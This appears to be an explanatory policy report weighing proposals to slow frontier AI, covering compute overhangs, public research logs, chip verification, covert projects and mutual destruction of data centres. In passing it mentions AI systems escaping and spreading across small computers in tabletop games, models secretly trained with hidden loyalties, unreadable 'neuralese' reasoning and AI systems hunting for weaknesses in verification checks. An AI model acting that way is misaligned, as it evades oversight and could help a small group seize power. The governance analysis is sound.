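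But a company could look for the most lenient assessor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A government could prevent some of this by assigning assessors itself, but officials would then have more influence over the results, and a bad government could misuse the rule more easily.

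### How fast a paced frontier could move

A company under any of these rules except the pause might still improve its AI faster than it does today. The IFP report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), allows for this in its definition of pacing. Its thresholds would cover only the riskiest kinds of automated research. A company that moved chips and staff out of that research could use them to make AI safer, develop new applications, or help society withstand AI-assisted attacks.

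Nothing would change for a company until it crossed a threshold, and after that its other research could continue at full speed. Fist and colleagues leave the thresholds to later analysis and want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to write guidelines for managing rapid progress. The policy would also rely on incentives. A company that expected the risky research to put it far ahead of its rivals might need a very large incentive to give up that research.

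They are most concerned about sudden jumps like the one in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If AI research became fully automated, similar jumps might come every week or even every day. If there is now one jump a year and automation would bring one a week, a rule that allowed four a year would make progress 13 times slower than without the rule, but four times as fast as today.

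Many supporters of pacing seem to want something like this. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, who signed the July statement by AI company employees. Ball says most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

*AI 2040* would hold AI progress closer to its historical pace, while Scher and colleagues would try to stop progress. If progress came in four jumps a year, people would have 13 weeks to study each jump before the next, only two weeks more than METR's assessment of Anthropic took.

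## Growing through computing power or through better algorithms

Governments that let AI improve at a controlled pace must also choose whether it improves mainly through more chips or better algorithms. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* relies mostly on chips. The largest training runs would grow from 10²⁶ operations today to 10³² in 2035, a millionfold increase, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Meanwhile, the Consortium would slow algorithmic progress by banning methods it considers too dangerous, as in the 2031 dispute over continual learning.

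Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit, thinks this choice could make a race much more dangerous if the deal failed. He leans towards freezing the supply of chips first and letting software improve slowly.

### Why rely on chips

Inspectors can count chips and guards can protect them, but an algorithm can leak through an email or a researcher's memory. This difference matters most for covert projects, which would run on hidden chips. If legal developers became ten times as effective through a better algorithm that leaked, a covert project could use it too and would fall no further behind. The covert project would gain nothing if legal developers instead made the same progress by using ten times as many chips in inspected data centres.

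Extra chips also let developers choose safer designs that use more compute. Today's reasoning models work through problems in text, which people and other AI systems can read. A model might reason more efficiently by passing long lists of numbers from one step to the next, but people couldn't read this "neuralese" directly. The extra compute needed for the readable design is a safety tax, meaning the additional money, compute or time it takes to build an AI system more safely. If the readable design needs 20 times the compute and developers have 100 times as much as before, they can use it and still have a fivefold increase left over.

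### The compute overhang

Under the deal in *AI 2040*, governments hold back algorithmic progress just as AI is about to automate research, but companies keep adding chips. If the deal then failed, anyone who restarted the race would have far more compute than in 2030. Davidson calls this compute overhang "dry tinder" in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, July 2026).

He calculates its effect from the AI Futures Project's own estimates. The world's stock of compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. Each tenfold rise makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

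Three years of compute growth at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year come to 2.1 by the start of 2033, which Davidson rounds to 2, or 100 times as much compute as in 2030. Another year at 0.7 and six years at 0.2 add 1.9, for a total of about 10,000 times as much by 2040. Each order of magnitude would make an intelligence explosion five times as fast, so it would be 25 times as fast in 2033 and 625 times as fast in 2040, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

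The factor of five is uncertain, and the calculation multiplies by it four times by 2040. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) gives a best guess of six, with an 80% confidence interval from 3.5 to 8. The table shows how long the one-year explosion would take under different factors.

| Speed-up from each tenfold rise in compute | In 2033, with 100 times the compute | In 2040, with 10,000 times the compute |
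|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |

Even with a factor of three, which is below Larsen's interval, the explosion would take less than a week in 2040. In 2033, though, governments would have almost six weeks to react instead of two. With a factor of five, the explosion in 2040 would take about a day and a half if compute grows by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year after 2034, and five hours if it grows by 0.3.

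The figures for 2040 are the least reliable. Larsen estimates how much a developer would slow down if it had a tenth of the compute. Davidson's calculation applies a similar estimate in the opposite direction, to four successive tenfold increases in compute, and nobody has done AI research with that many chips.

Some steps, such as repairing equipment or waiting for real-world test results, also take time however many chips a developer has. If such steps took up 5% of the original year, they would still take 18 days. The whole explosion would then last about a month in 2033 and 19 days in 2040. That would still be very fast but would give the other countries a much better chance to notice the breach and disable the data centres involved.

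### Banned algorithms and more possible racers

The Consortium's bans would create a second overhang, a stock of powerful, publicly known methods that developers aren't allowed to use. A country that broke the deal could start using them almost immediately. If these methods sped up research as much as another tenfold rise in compute would, the explosion in 2033 would take three days instead of two weeks.

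Adding compute would probably enlarge this stock, because many improvements help more in larger training runs. In experiments that Forethought cites, training runs of 10¹⁵ operations showed the transformer needing about 1/6 of the compute of the design it replaced, and runs of 10¹⁷ showed it needing 1/28. The researchers extrapolated this to 1/91 at the scale of the first transformers in 2017, a much larger gain than the one Scher and colleagues cite.

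The same research estimates that better algorithms made training 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 while training runs were growing. If runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold.

Large gains are also hard to overlook. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer by now, even a terrible version would be about 100 times as efficient as the older design at today's scale, so someone would soon find it. A millionfold increase in training runs could reveal other methods of this kind. The Consortium could still ban them, but each one would increase the reward for breaking the deal.

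More projects would also be able to break the slowdown, because *AI 2040* calls for dozens of companies to reach the frontier. If each project had a 0.1% chance a year of secretly starting an intelligence explosion, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did so over ten years would be 3% with three projects and 26% with thirty. The real chances wouldn't be independent because, as Forethought points out, a project that feared being overtaken would be tempted to start one first.

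China would also be better placed to win a race. Davidson puts the United States' share of compute at 80% before the deal and 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. Chinese companies would have caught up in algorithms, because everyone's research would be public. He worries that a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator, though he thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

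The compute overhang matters less the more dangerous the world would be without a deal. Suppose a race today has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, a deal that holds has a 2% chance, and a deal that collapses after years of building chips has a 50% chance. The deal then reduces the risk only if it has more than a five-in-six chance of holding. If instead a race today has a 90% chance of causing extinction and a collapse raises this to 95%, the deal is worth trying even if it has a 90% chance of collapsing.

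People who doubt an intelligence explosion is coming therefore have more reason to worry about the overhang. If a chip shortage is preventing an explosion today, building 10,000 times as many chips could make one possible.

### Freezing the hardware instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban the construction of new data centres and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. If the deal failed, there would be no enormous stock of new chips to speed up the race.

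A freeze would slow AI a lot if compute is the main bottleneck. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models growth in the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. In the model, halving compute growth also halves this growth, because developers need compute to test new algorithms as well as to train models. When growth in the number of human researchers is included, task-length growth falls by about 45% instead. By the same arithmetic, stopping compute growth entirely would leave about a tenth of the progress.

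But the model rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which is the main danger once AI can do the research. Such an explosion may be less likely than past data on algorithms suggest, because some algorithms work better at larger scale, and part of their apparent improvement came from growing training runs.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) expects the correction to be small. He thinks companies probably measure their progress every few months, so compute doesn't grow much between measurements. In his example, which uses invented numbers, the correction lowers the annual efficiency gain from about threefold to 2.5-fold. If he is right, governments that froze hardware would still have to restrain software progress.

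They would also lose the extra compute needed for readable designs. Davidson replies that people will eventually have to learn to align systems that reason in neuralese, or enforce a ban on them forever. With more chips, developers could first build very capable systems that reason in text, then use them to work out how to make neuralese safe. Under a freeze, developers would have to begin that work with weaker systems.

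There would also be fewer of those systems. Alexander's tens of billions of researcher-years depend on running huge numbers of AI systems at once. With a ten-thousandth of the chips, the same systems could supply only a few million researcher-years, although better software would reduce the computing power each one needs.

The other main drawback is that software leaks to covert projects. Davidson suggests three ways to limit this:

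- Companies could improve their security.
- Developers could favour scale-dependent algorithms, which would be of little use to a project with few chips.
- They could design software and chips together, so that stolen software would run badly on other hardware.

The evidence on scale-dependent algorithms makes the second idea more plausible, but a state with a large hidden cluster might still benefit.

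### Which choice is easier to reverse

Davidson says he doesn't know which approach is safer. He argues for starting with software because it preserves option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Over time, governments will learn whether they can find covert projects, keep software from leaking, and reliably destroy a cheater's data centres. If they have frozen hardware and find they can't align the new software, they can start building chips again, though this would take a while. But if they have built thousands of times as many chips and find they can't control them, they would have to destroy data centres and factories on which much of the economy depends.

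Knowledge is even harder to take back than chips. Governments could scrap a data centre at great cost, but they couldn't make the people in a covert project forget an algorithm. A growing stock of legal chips also leaves a hidden cluster further behind. If world compute grew 10,000-fold while the hidden cluster stayed the same size, the cluster would need algorithms 10,000 times as efficient as everyone else's to keep its relative position. Growing through chips first therefore protects better against covert projects, although growing through software first protects better against an open collapse of the deal.

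The AI Futures Project has not rejected Davidson's alternative. Larsen would like someone to write a version of the scenario that limits capabilities mainly through compute, and thinks this approach might be easier to enforce. In the comments on the project's announcement, a staff member of Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, proposed a similar "Plan A*" that would let algorithms improve but heavily restrict the supply of compute. The staff member thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another commenter ranked Plan A* among about five plans that can compete with the published one.

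### A sudden algorithmic advance

Limits on large data centres might not help if someone discovered an algorithm for building superhuman AI on modest hardware. A reader who raised this in the same comments thought researchers would probably find and publish such an algorithm. The reader wanted governments to restrict advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances, and to place Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones.

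One commenter replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, so a small laboratory was unlikely to make the discovery. Forethought's account of the transformer supports part of this reply, since the transformer's advantage was much smaller in small training runs. But Forethought relies mostly on evidence about how well models predict text, and says the evidence for later stages of training is inconclusive. An entirely new kind of AI might also depend less on scale than language models do.

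A single advance is usually far too small to make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Amodei as saying that companies often find improvements equivalent to about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes twice, and occasionally ten times. To match legal developers with a thousandth of their compute, a covert project would need three tenfold advances that those developers weren't using. In *AI 2040*, banned algorithms could give a covert project advances that legal developers weren't using.

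Another commenter first argued that a more efficient algorithm would still need a large model, then withdrew the argument. The commenter realised that because *AI 2040* holds algorithms back while compute grows, an easily found breakthrough would have a bigger effect there than in a world where algorithms advanced and chips were scarce.

One of the scenario's defenders replied that secrecy would have benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety claims. Another problem is that both governments would learn of any breakthrough through their people in each other's laboratories. If the algorithm needed little hardware, each government could then run it in secret, and neither could be sure the other wasn't doing so.

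## Making AI research public during the slowdown

*AI 2040* proposes that companies publish nearly all their AI research, which the AI Futures Project calls total research transparency. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo lists it second among the plan's principles, after buying time. Greenblatt, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, thinks that verification and very strong transparency would help a lot even if governments carried out the rest of the plan badly.

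Making AI research public is mainly meant to help regulators, who would have to keep deciding which methods are too dangerous. The project thinks they would decide better if everyone could see the evidence.

### What companies would publish

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, separates inference data centres, which run approved models for customers, from research data centres, which train new models and run experiments. Companies would still own their research data centres but would put them on shared campuses, where US and Chinese monitors would make sure that every company logs what it does.

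The logs go into two databases on the campus. The closed database holds model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the intermediate numbers the model computes as it runs, and much of the training data. No human may look inside it, not even the company's own researchers. The open database holds everything else, including code, prompts and the reasoning that AI systems write down. Anyone may request material from the open database, and everything that leaves the campus also goes into a free public record.

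To protect the weights, the plan caps all outgoing data at about one megabyte a second and auctions the capacity. A megabyte holds roughly 500 pages of plain text, so a new algorithm could leak in a second. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take 12 days to steal if a thief had the whole channel, and more than three years if the thief hid the weights in 1% of the traffic. The cap gives monitors time to notice a theft but wouldn't stop a patient thief by itself.

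Anyone could also pay for time on the research chips and get the same access as a company's own researchers. They could test a half-trained model or have an AI system analyse the open database. Customers' conversations would not be made public. The use of models in dangerous fields, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, would be logged, and guards would physically carry the logs to the research campuses for safety researchers to study.

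In the AI Futures Project's account of a 2031 dispute over continual learning, outsiders notice the technique through these records, and the argument over banning it also takes place in public. After the ban, anyone can search the records for companies still using it.

### Better rules and more safety researchers

Today, a government that wants to know whether a new training method is dangerous has to ask the company that invented it, because hardly anyone else has seen the evidence. That company has a stake in the answer. Rival companies would be more critical, but they also stand to lose from rules that restrict the whole industry. Under total transparency, academics and nonprofits could check the companies' claims, and a court could judge whether a regulator had acted reasonably.

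Publication would also let more people do safety research. The *Transparency Plan* estimates that only a small fraction of people with the right expertise can now study the latest models, because most work outside the leading companies.

Companies would also have less reason to develop dangerous methods in secret. Many researchers think AI systems should keep reasoning in readable text, but each company has a motive to study neuralese, which people can't read, in case a rival does it first. If every experiment were public, a company could see that its rivals weren't working on neuralese, and it would gain little by starting, since rivals could copy any success. Government audits alone wouldn't remove this motive, because a company could still keep a successful method from its rivals.

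A reader commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the project's forum announcement, thinks this argument leaves out the advantage of moving first. A company that has trained a model with a new method can sell it while rivals are still training theirs. Public logs would let rivals start copying as soon as the first experiments looked promising, which would shorten that lead but not remove it.

### Hidden loyalties and concentrated power

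A company could secretly train a model to favour its chief executive or a political party. If officials and soldiers came to rely on that model, its hidden loyalty could help a small group take power. The *Transparency Plan* argues that public training records would almost eliminate this threat, unless the US and Chinese governments colluded to hide something.

Publishing the research may not be enough for outsiders to detect a hidden loyalty in a model. In the comments on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the project's reply to a critic, a project member acknowledged that most training data would be in the closed database, where only AI systems could audit it. Another commenter argued that auditors need the weights more as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training, because code and data reveal little about what a model has learned from its rewards. The project opposes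 releasing weights because anyone who has them can remove a model's safeguards with far less compute than it takes to train a new model. Outsiders could still test the models on campus, but those tests may not reveal a loyalty that appears only in rare situations.

Transparency would also spread power by helping dozens of companies in many countries reach the frontier. A user who distrusted one country's models could switch to another's. If a regulator punished a company, the public could check whether the company had done something dangerous or the regulator was retaliating for political reasons.

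Séb Krier, the critic, works at an AI company and used to work for the UK government. He objects that the plan gives states more power over technology, when states have caused more of history's horrors than companies have. The project replies that the US president can already commandeer a company or block its exports, and that publication would let everyone else see what the government sees. But publication would stop an abuse only if courts, voters or foreign governments were able to act on what they saw. Krier also doubts that the Chinese public would ever see what Chinese regulators were doing.

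### What a risk assessor can see today

The best evidence for the plan comes from *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026), which describes trying to assess AI companies without that transparency. Cotra worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which examined the risk of losing control of AI systems at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

METR had to justify each question in advance by showing how it related to misalignment. It could ask whether a company's models reasoned in neuralese (all four companies said they did not), but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. As a result, it had little chance of finding a danger it had not already thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and companies could redact them. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence. When they could talk to a wider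 group, the discussion raised considerations they had missed.

Cotra thinks total transparency would let scientists work out together which practices are dangerous, and would then make compliance almost trivial to check. Regulators wouldn't have to define every edge case, because competitors could point out when a company broke the spirit of a rule. But she calls the policy "a very tall order" and expects the world to settle for something more limited, based on outside auditors. Cotra works at METR, which is developing that more limited version, so her preference for something stronger carries some weight. Her experience shows how much assessors miss when their access is restricted, but it can't show that governments would make wise rules if they had all the evidence.

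### Two more closed designs and what would leak

The *Transparency Plan* also describes two designs that would protect algorithms better. In one, filtered transparency, researchers work inside a secure site with US and Chinese auditors, who write reports that the public sees in redacted form. But the researchers can go home, and they would take what they had learned with them.

Algorithmic security closes that gap by forbidding researchers and auditors from leaving the site or sending information out. Even reports are too risky, because someone could hide model weights in them. Outside governments would therefore have to trust the auditors almost completely. In all three designs, finished models go to inference data centres so that customers can use them.

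The supplement gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each design: 67%, 47% and 14%. The first figure is below 100% because some progress consists of huge datasets that would stay in the closed database. One of the scenario's writers has used these figures to estimate how much of all AI progress a covert project could use, and how much of the information that matters for safety decisions would reach the public:

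| Design | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | All progress usable by a covert project | Safety information made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The calculation assumes that half of progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. A covert project can't copy a rival's compute, but stolen weights would give it the results of that compute. The totals are therefore:

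- Total research transparency: 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10% = 38.5%
- Filtered transparency: 0.5 × 47% + 0.5 × 1% = 24%
- Algorithmic security: 0.5 × 14% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 7.05%

The writer's table labels the first column as the share "defended", which must be a mistake. The *Transparency Plan* labels the same figures as leaked, and the totals are right only if that label is correct. If the figures were shares defended, algorithmic security would leak 43% of all progress, twice as much as total transparency.

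On these estimates, filtered transparency is a poor compromise. It reduces the leak by 14 percentage points but hides half of the safety information from the public. Algorithmic security reduces the leak much more, but the public would learn nothing. The estimates are guesses by people who say they aren't security experts. The same writer assumes elsewhere that algorithms would leak entirely to covert projects. If all the data leaked too, the total for full transparency would be 55%.

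The result also depends on how much progress comes from compute rather than algorithms. *AI 2040* proposes that most of it come from compute. If compute supplied 80%, the totals would fall to about 21%, 10% and 3%. Under Davidson's proposal to freeze hardware and let software improve, nearly all progress would come from algorithms, and the totals would approach 67%, 47% and 14%. Governments that chose his approach would have a much stronger reason to keep research closed.

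### The case for keeping research closed

The AI Futures Project accepts that published algorithms would help covert projects. Its main defence is to stop companies from discovering dangerous algorithms, since it considers hiding such algorithms from a determined state extremely difficult. Whether that is enough depends partly on how large a covert project could be. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many members of the team had different intuitions about the possible size and remain very uncertain.

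Published methods could also make existing models more dangerous, as the reader who raised the first-mover advantage points out. People have already downloaded the weights of many capable models, and no government can recall them. If someone published a cheap way to improve such models, a covert project could use it without training a large model of its own. Scher and colleagues propose limiting further training of old models for a similar reason.

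The forum reader who wanted security clearances for AI researchers thinks publication would speed AI up. The reader argues that most advances in AI came from people giving their discoveries away, as when Google published the transformer and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. The project expects publication to slow AI down, because companies would have less reason to look for algorithms they can't keep to themselves.

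Making AI research public could slow progress or speed it up. Companies might pay for fewer discoveries, but each discovery would reach everyone at once, and many researchers would keep working out of curiosity. *AI 2040* proposes to slow progress mainly by banning dangerous research. If those bans were weak, making research public could well speed up progress overall.

Publication is also irreversible. Another reader of the announcement argues that when experts disagree this much about openness and security, governments should prefer policies they can change later. They could start with filtered transparency and open the records once they knew more about covert projects. Larsen says that total transparency is not "load bearing" and that the project's plan could work with less.

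### Trade secrets and the cost of safety research

Total transparency would destroy much of the value of the leading companies' trade secrets. Krier objects that this would weaken property rights and discourage innovation. The AI Futures Project agrees that companies would have less incentive to invent algorithms but calls this "a feature, not a bug", because it wants fewer new algorithms.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so a government that forced companies to disclose them might owe compensation. It could instead give companies temporary patents on what they publish, so that others could inspect the research but rivals couldn't use it freely. The *Transparency Plan* predicts that leading companies and much of the US executive branch will oppose the policy.

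Companies would also have less reason to pay for safety research, because rivals could copy it (a free-rider problem). Suppose a safety method costs $100 million to develop and would save each of 30 companies $10 million. The industry would save $300 million, but no company would develop the method alone, because that company would lose $90 million.

One of the scenario's writers suggests large subsidies for alignment research. In the example, just over $90 million would be enough. But officials would have to decide which research to fund, and even experienced researchers often disagree about that. The writer also suggests granting patents on safety methods, which would let the inventors deploy more capable models for a time. Such patents would revive the competition over capabilities that transparency is supposed to reduce, and rivals' models would be less safe if they couldn't use a patented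 method.

Subsidies might not help with research that embarrasses the company doing it. The *Transparency Plan* warns of "safety theater", in which companies avoid tests that could reveal bad behaviour because they would have to publish the results. Outsiders could buy compute and run those tests themselves, but they would also need funding.

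## Checking compliance and responding to a breach

Public records of AI research help only if they cover all of it. A government that slows down will want to know that its rival's declared data centres are used as their owners say, and that no large data centre is undeclared. It will also want a way to respond to any breach it finds.

### Finding and counting the chips

Frontier AI needs huge numbers of chips, and a building full of them is hard to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives these as reasons for monitoring compute rather than data or algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten, the supply of new chips is also easy to control because only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, can design them.

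Existing chips are harder to account for. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his team estimates about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres owned by big companies, though he called the figure uncertain. If governments declared those sites, inspectors wouldn't have to look for laptops or the odd server in a start-up's office.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares physical inspections with chips that report their own location. Inspections could begin immediately, but only if governments let inspectors in. Satellite monitoring doesn't require permission, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends it as an independent check on what companies publish. Satellite images can show that a data centre exists, but not what its chips are doing.

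Smuggling could spoil a deal that both governments wanted. If China had lost track of smuggled chips, it couldn't prove to the United States that it wasn't hiding them. Kokotajlo therefore thinks it matters more whether Beijing knows where China's chips are than whether Washington does. He thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them, since weak enforcement encourages smuggling.

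### Telling customer service from training

Most versions of a slowdown let companies keep serving customers, so inspectors have to distinguish that work (inference) from training. One difference is that thousands of chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates to a single model, while a small group of chips can answer a customer alone. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between small groups of chips. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments on AI chips in which such limits separated training from inference.

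Inspectors could also install network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. Kokotajlo's team puts the cost of verification hardware at 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre, after an initial outlay of a few billion dollars. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates the cost of taps separately:

| Estimate | Share of data centre cost | For a $10 billion data centre |
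|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, verification hardware | 0.1–1% | $10–100 million |
| Cankaya, taps between the data centre and the outside world | under 0.01% | under $1 million |
| Cankaya, taps on traffic inside the data centre | about 0.2–1.5% | $20–150 million |

Cankaya's range for the inner taps is somewhat higher than the AI Futures Project's for everything, but even 1.5% is small compared with what companies already spend on chips. The inner taps would carry too much data for inspectors to record in full, so Cankaya expects them to sample it at random and expand the system in stages.

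Checking random samples can be quite effective at catching false records. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which a data centre first commits to a record of what its chips did, so that nobody can alter it later. Inspectors then choose entries at random and repeat the computations in a sealed facility with no outside connection. If a company had falsified 1% of its entries, a check of 300 would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Inspectors would repeat the work on several kinds of hardware to avoid relying on any one manufacturer.

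Such detailed checks may be necessary. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as the share of compute that goes to training, are not detailed enough to rule out covert development. The minimum shares for customers and safety work that Lifland and colleagues propose are such totals. They might be enough for a US regulator who can question employees and take a company to court, but two governments that distrust each other would probably need more detail.

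The technology for verifying compliance isn't ready yet. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with a serious effort, countries could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years, without relying on speculative technical advances. They would have to build and install special hardware and set up a data centre, verified by both sides, where computers could check private records without revealing them. In *AI 2040*, governments have only about six months in 2029 to set up inspections. If serious work started only then, inspectors might spend the first few years counting chips and switching some off, with little idea of what the remaining chips were being used for.

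IFP wants the United States to start work on verification now. It recommends a consortium of government and industry to develop verification technology, shared hardware for testing it, and one fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to find ways of monitoring compute without the other country's cooperation, which would help most with undeclared chips.

### How much compute could stay hidden

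The AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI compute to a covert project, with an 80% confidence interval from 0.1% to 1.4%. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, that both governments are competent, and that China diverts only as much as it can without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of the diversion. Alexander's figure of 1.5% for chips that governments might not find is just above the top of this range.

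The project also worked through an example in which the Chinese government hides a data centre beneath a hydroelectric power station. It calculated how much electricity the site would need, how smuggled chips would reach it, and how fast its AI would improve.

The central estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of about 300 million when the deal begins. That is a large project by today's standards. At half their top speed, 1.5 million H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a day and a half, which is more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with. The estimate is reassuring only because legal developers would have far more computing power.

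Past smuggling is a rough guide to how much compute China could hide. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 was about 3% of the world's compute, six times the share that the AI Futures Project expects China to hide. But a smuggled chip isn't necessarily hidden, because it may be running in a large data centre that inspectors could visit. World compute is also growing so fast that those 660,000 would be only about 0.2% of the 300 million. Smuggling does show that many chips can change hands illegally despite export controls, though the deal would have much stricter checks.

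The danger from the hidden chips depends on how much a shortage of compute slows research. Suppose a leading company with 20% of the world's compute could complete an intelligence explosion in a year. If each tenfold cut in compute makes an explosion six times slower, as Larsen guesses, a covert project with 0.5%, a fortieth as much, would need about 18 years. With 1.4% it would need about eight, so it could finish before a ten-year slowdown ended. Stolen or published algorithms would shorten both times.

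Kokotajlo replies that it is inconsistent to fear small covert projects but feel safe without a deal. If a project with so few chips could reach superintelligence in two years, companies with far more chips could do it in a few months. Using Larsen's factor, the company in the example would need about six weeks. This is a good argument that a race would be dangerous, but the covert project would still be just as dangerous to a country that has slowed down.

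Three or four of the AI Futures Project's tabletop games ended with an international agreement in force, a covert US or Chinese project running on smuggled chips, and an escaped AI system moving between small computers. The players ran out of time before learning which would win.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

If a country broke the deal openly, its rival would need a response stronger than a protest and less dangerous than a war. *AI 2040* proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can disable or destroy the data centres the other built after the deal. Doing so would remove the compute overhang.

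Kokotajlo describes two ways to do it and would use both. In one, each new American chip works only while it receives a coded "continue" signal from China, and each new Chinese chip needs a signal from the United States. Either government can then shut down the other's new chips by stopping its signal.

Because a government might suspect that its rival had found a way around the signal, the other method is physical. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada, within America's. In a crisis, each country could seize the other's sites, and Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips before they could be captured. He thinks such a seizure would be much less likely to start a world war than a missile attack on data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington.

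Each country would also keep some chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, in proportion to its compute before the deal. Davidson gives the shares in a footnote to Forethought's post on dry tinder:

| | Share of working compute in 2040 | Share of stored compute |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% |
| China | 20% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 45% | 12% |

After mutual destruction, the United States would have ten times as much compute as China, compared with less than twice as much before. These reserves would reassure Americans who worry that the deal lets China catch up. But they would also make China more reluctant to act against an American breach, since by acting it would lose most of the progress it had made in catching up.

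Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, also objects that the plan treats the host countries, Canada and Mongolia, as convenient locations rather than sovereign countries with their own interests. Kokotajlo says other countries could take their place, and that hosting would appeal to a country such as Mongolia, which has no AI industry and would gain money and influence. But a host that could seize the data centres would become a third party to every dispute. Kokotajlo finds it "very plausible" that negotiators would fail to agree on who gets to destroy what.

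### Acting in time

Davidson doubts that the threat would work as *AI 2040* needs it to. By his calculations, an intelligence explosion could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Even if inspectors noticed within days, the cheater might already have finished, or copied its new models and algorithms somewhere safe. Davidson also thinks highly reliable detection would be very hard against a country with millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the checks. He proposes that developers everywhere train their AI systems to refuse to look for such weaknesses, though he admits that people trying to strengthen the checks need to study them too.

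Kokotajlo proposes total research transparency. If auditors came once a month, a company could misbehave as soon as they left, or persuade a few officials that a dangerous experiment was harmless. With public logs, rival companies and foreign governments could spot the danger almost at once. But someone still has to recognise what the logs show and convince a government, and in 2040 there might be only hours to do it.

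*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest here. Radar stations can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can detect one. A dangerous AI project gives no such signal, so governments would depend on experts, who often disagree. A leader who expects experts to dispute every alarm will doubt that the rival would act on a real one.

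A country that decided to respond would then have to act quickly. Davidson worries that a cheater could fly in troops to defend its data centres and might already have disabled the shutdown mechanism. He suggests keeping each country's military away from its own overseas sites. A third power would make enforcement harder. If Europe reached the frontier and put some data centres within America's reach and others within China's, neither country could destroy all of them alone. The United States would have to trust China to help, and China and Europe might instead break the deal together.

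### Whether a country would use the threat

Davidson worries most that a government able to respond to a breach would choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects its rival to retaliate. Under this deal, a country would enforce it by destroying the violator's data centres, and would expect to lose its own in return. The fear of retaliation that prevents a nuclear attack would therefore discourage enforcement.

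Enforcement would also become more destructive over time. Destroying only the data centres wouldn't be enough, because a cheater with chip factories and billions of robots could soon rebuild them. *AI 2040* therefore proposes that the rival be able to destroy the factories and robots too, and Davidson concludes that enforcing the deal would destroy most of the physical economy. He points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, even though those controls do far less economic damage.

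Suppose a government believes that destroying its rival's data centres would prevent an AI catastrophe but lead to the loss of its own. If it thinks that loss would be a fifth as bad as the catastrophe, it should attack only when it puts the chance of catastrophe above 20%. If AI comes to run so much of the economy that the loss would be half as bad, the threshold rises to 50%. The threat to attack would therefore become less believable just as an intelligence explosion became faster.

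Kokotajlo wants a country to lose a lot if it destroys another's chips, so that no country does it over a tariff. He expects countries to settle lesser disputes with ordinary diplomatic pressure. The critic doubts that the prospect of a large loss would be enough to prevent misuse. China might gain from destroying both countries' chips if its economy depended on them less than America's did. Chinese leaders might also fear that an unstable US president would destroy the chips for no good reason.

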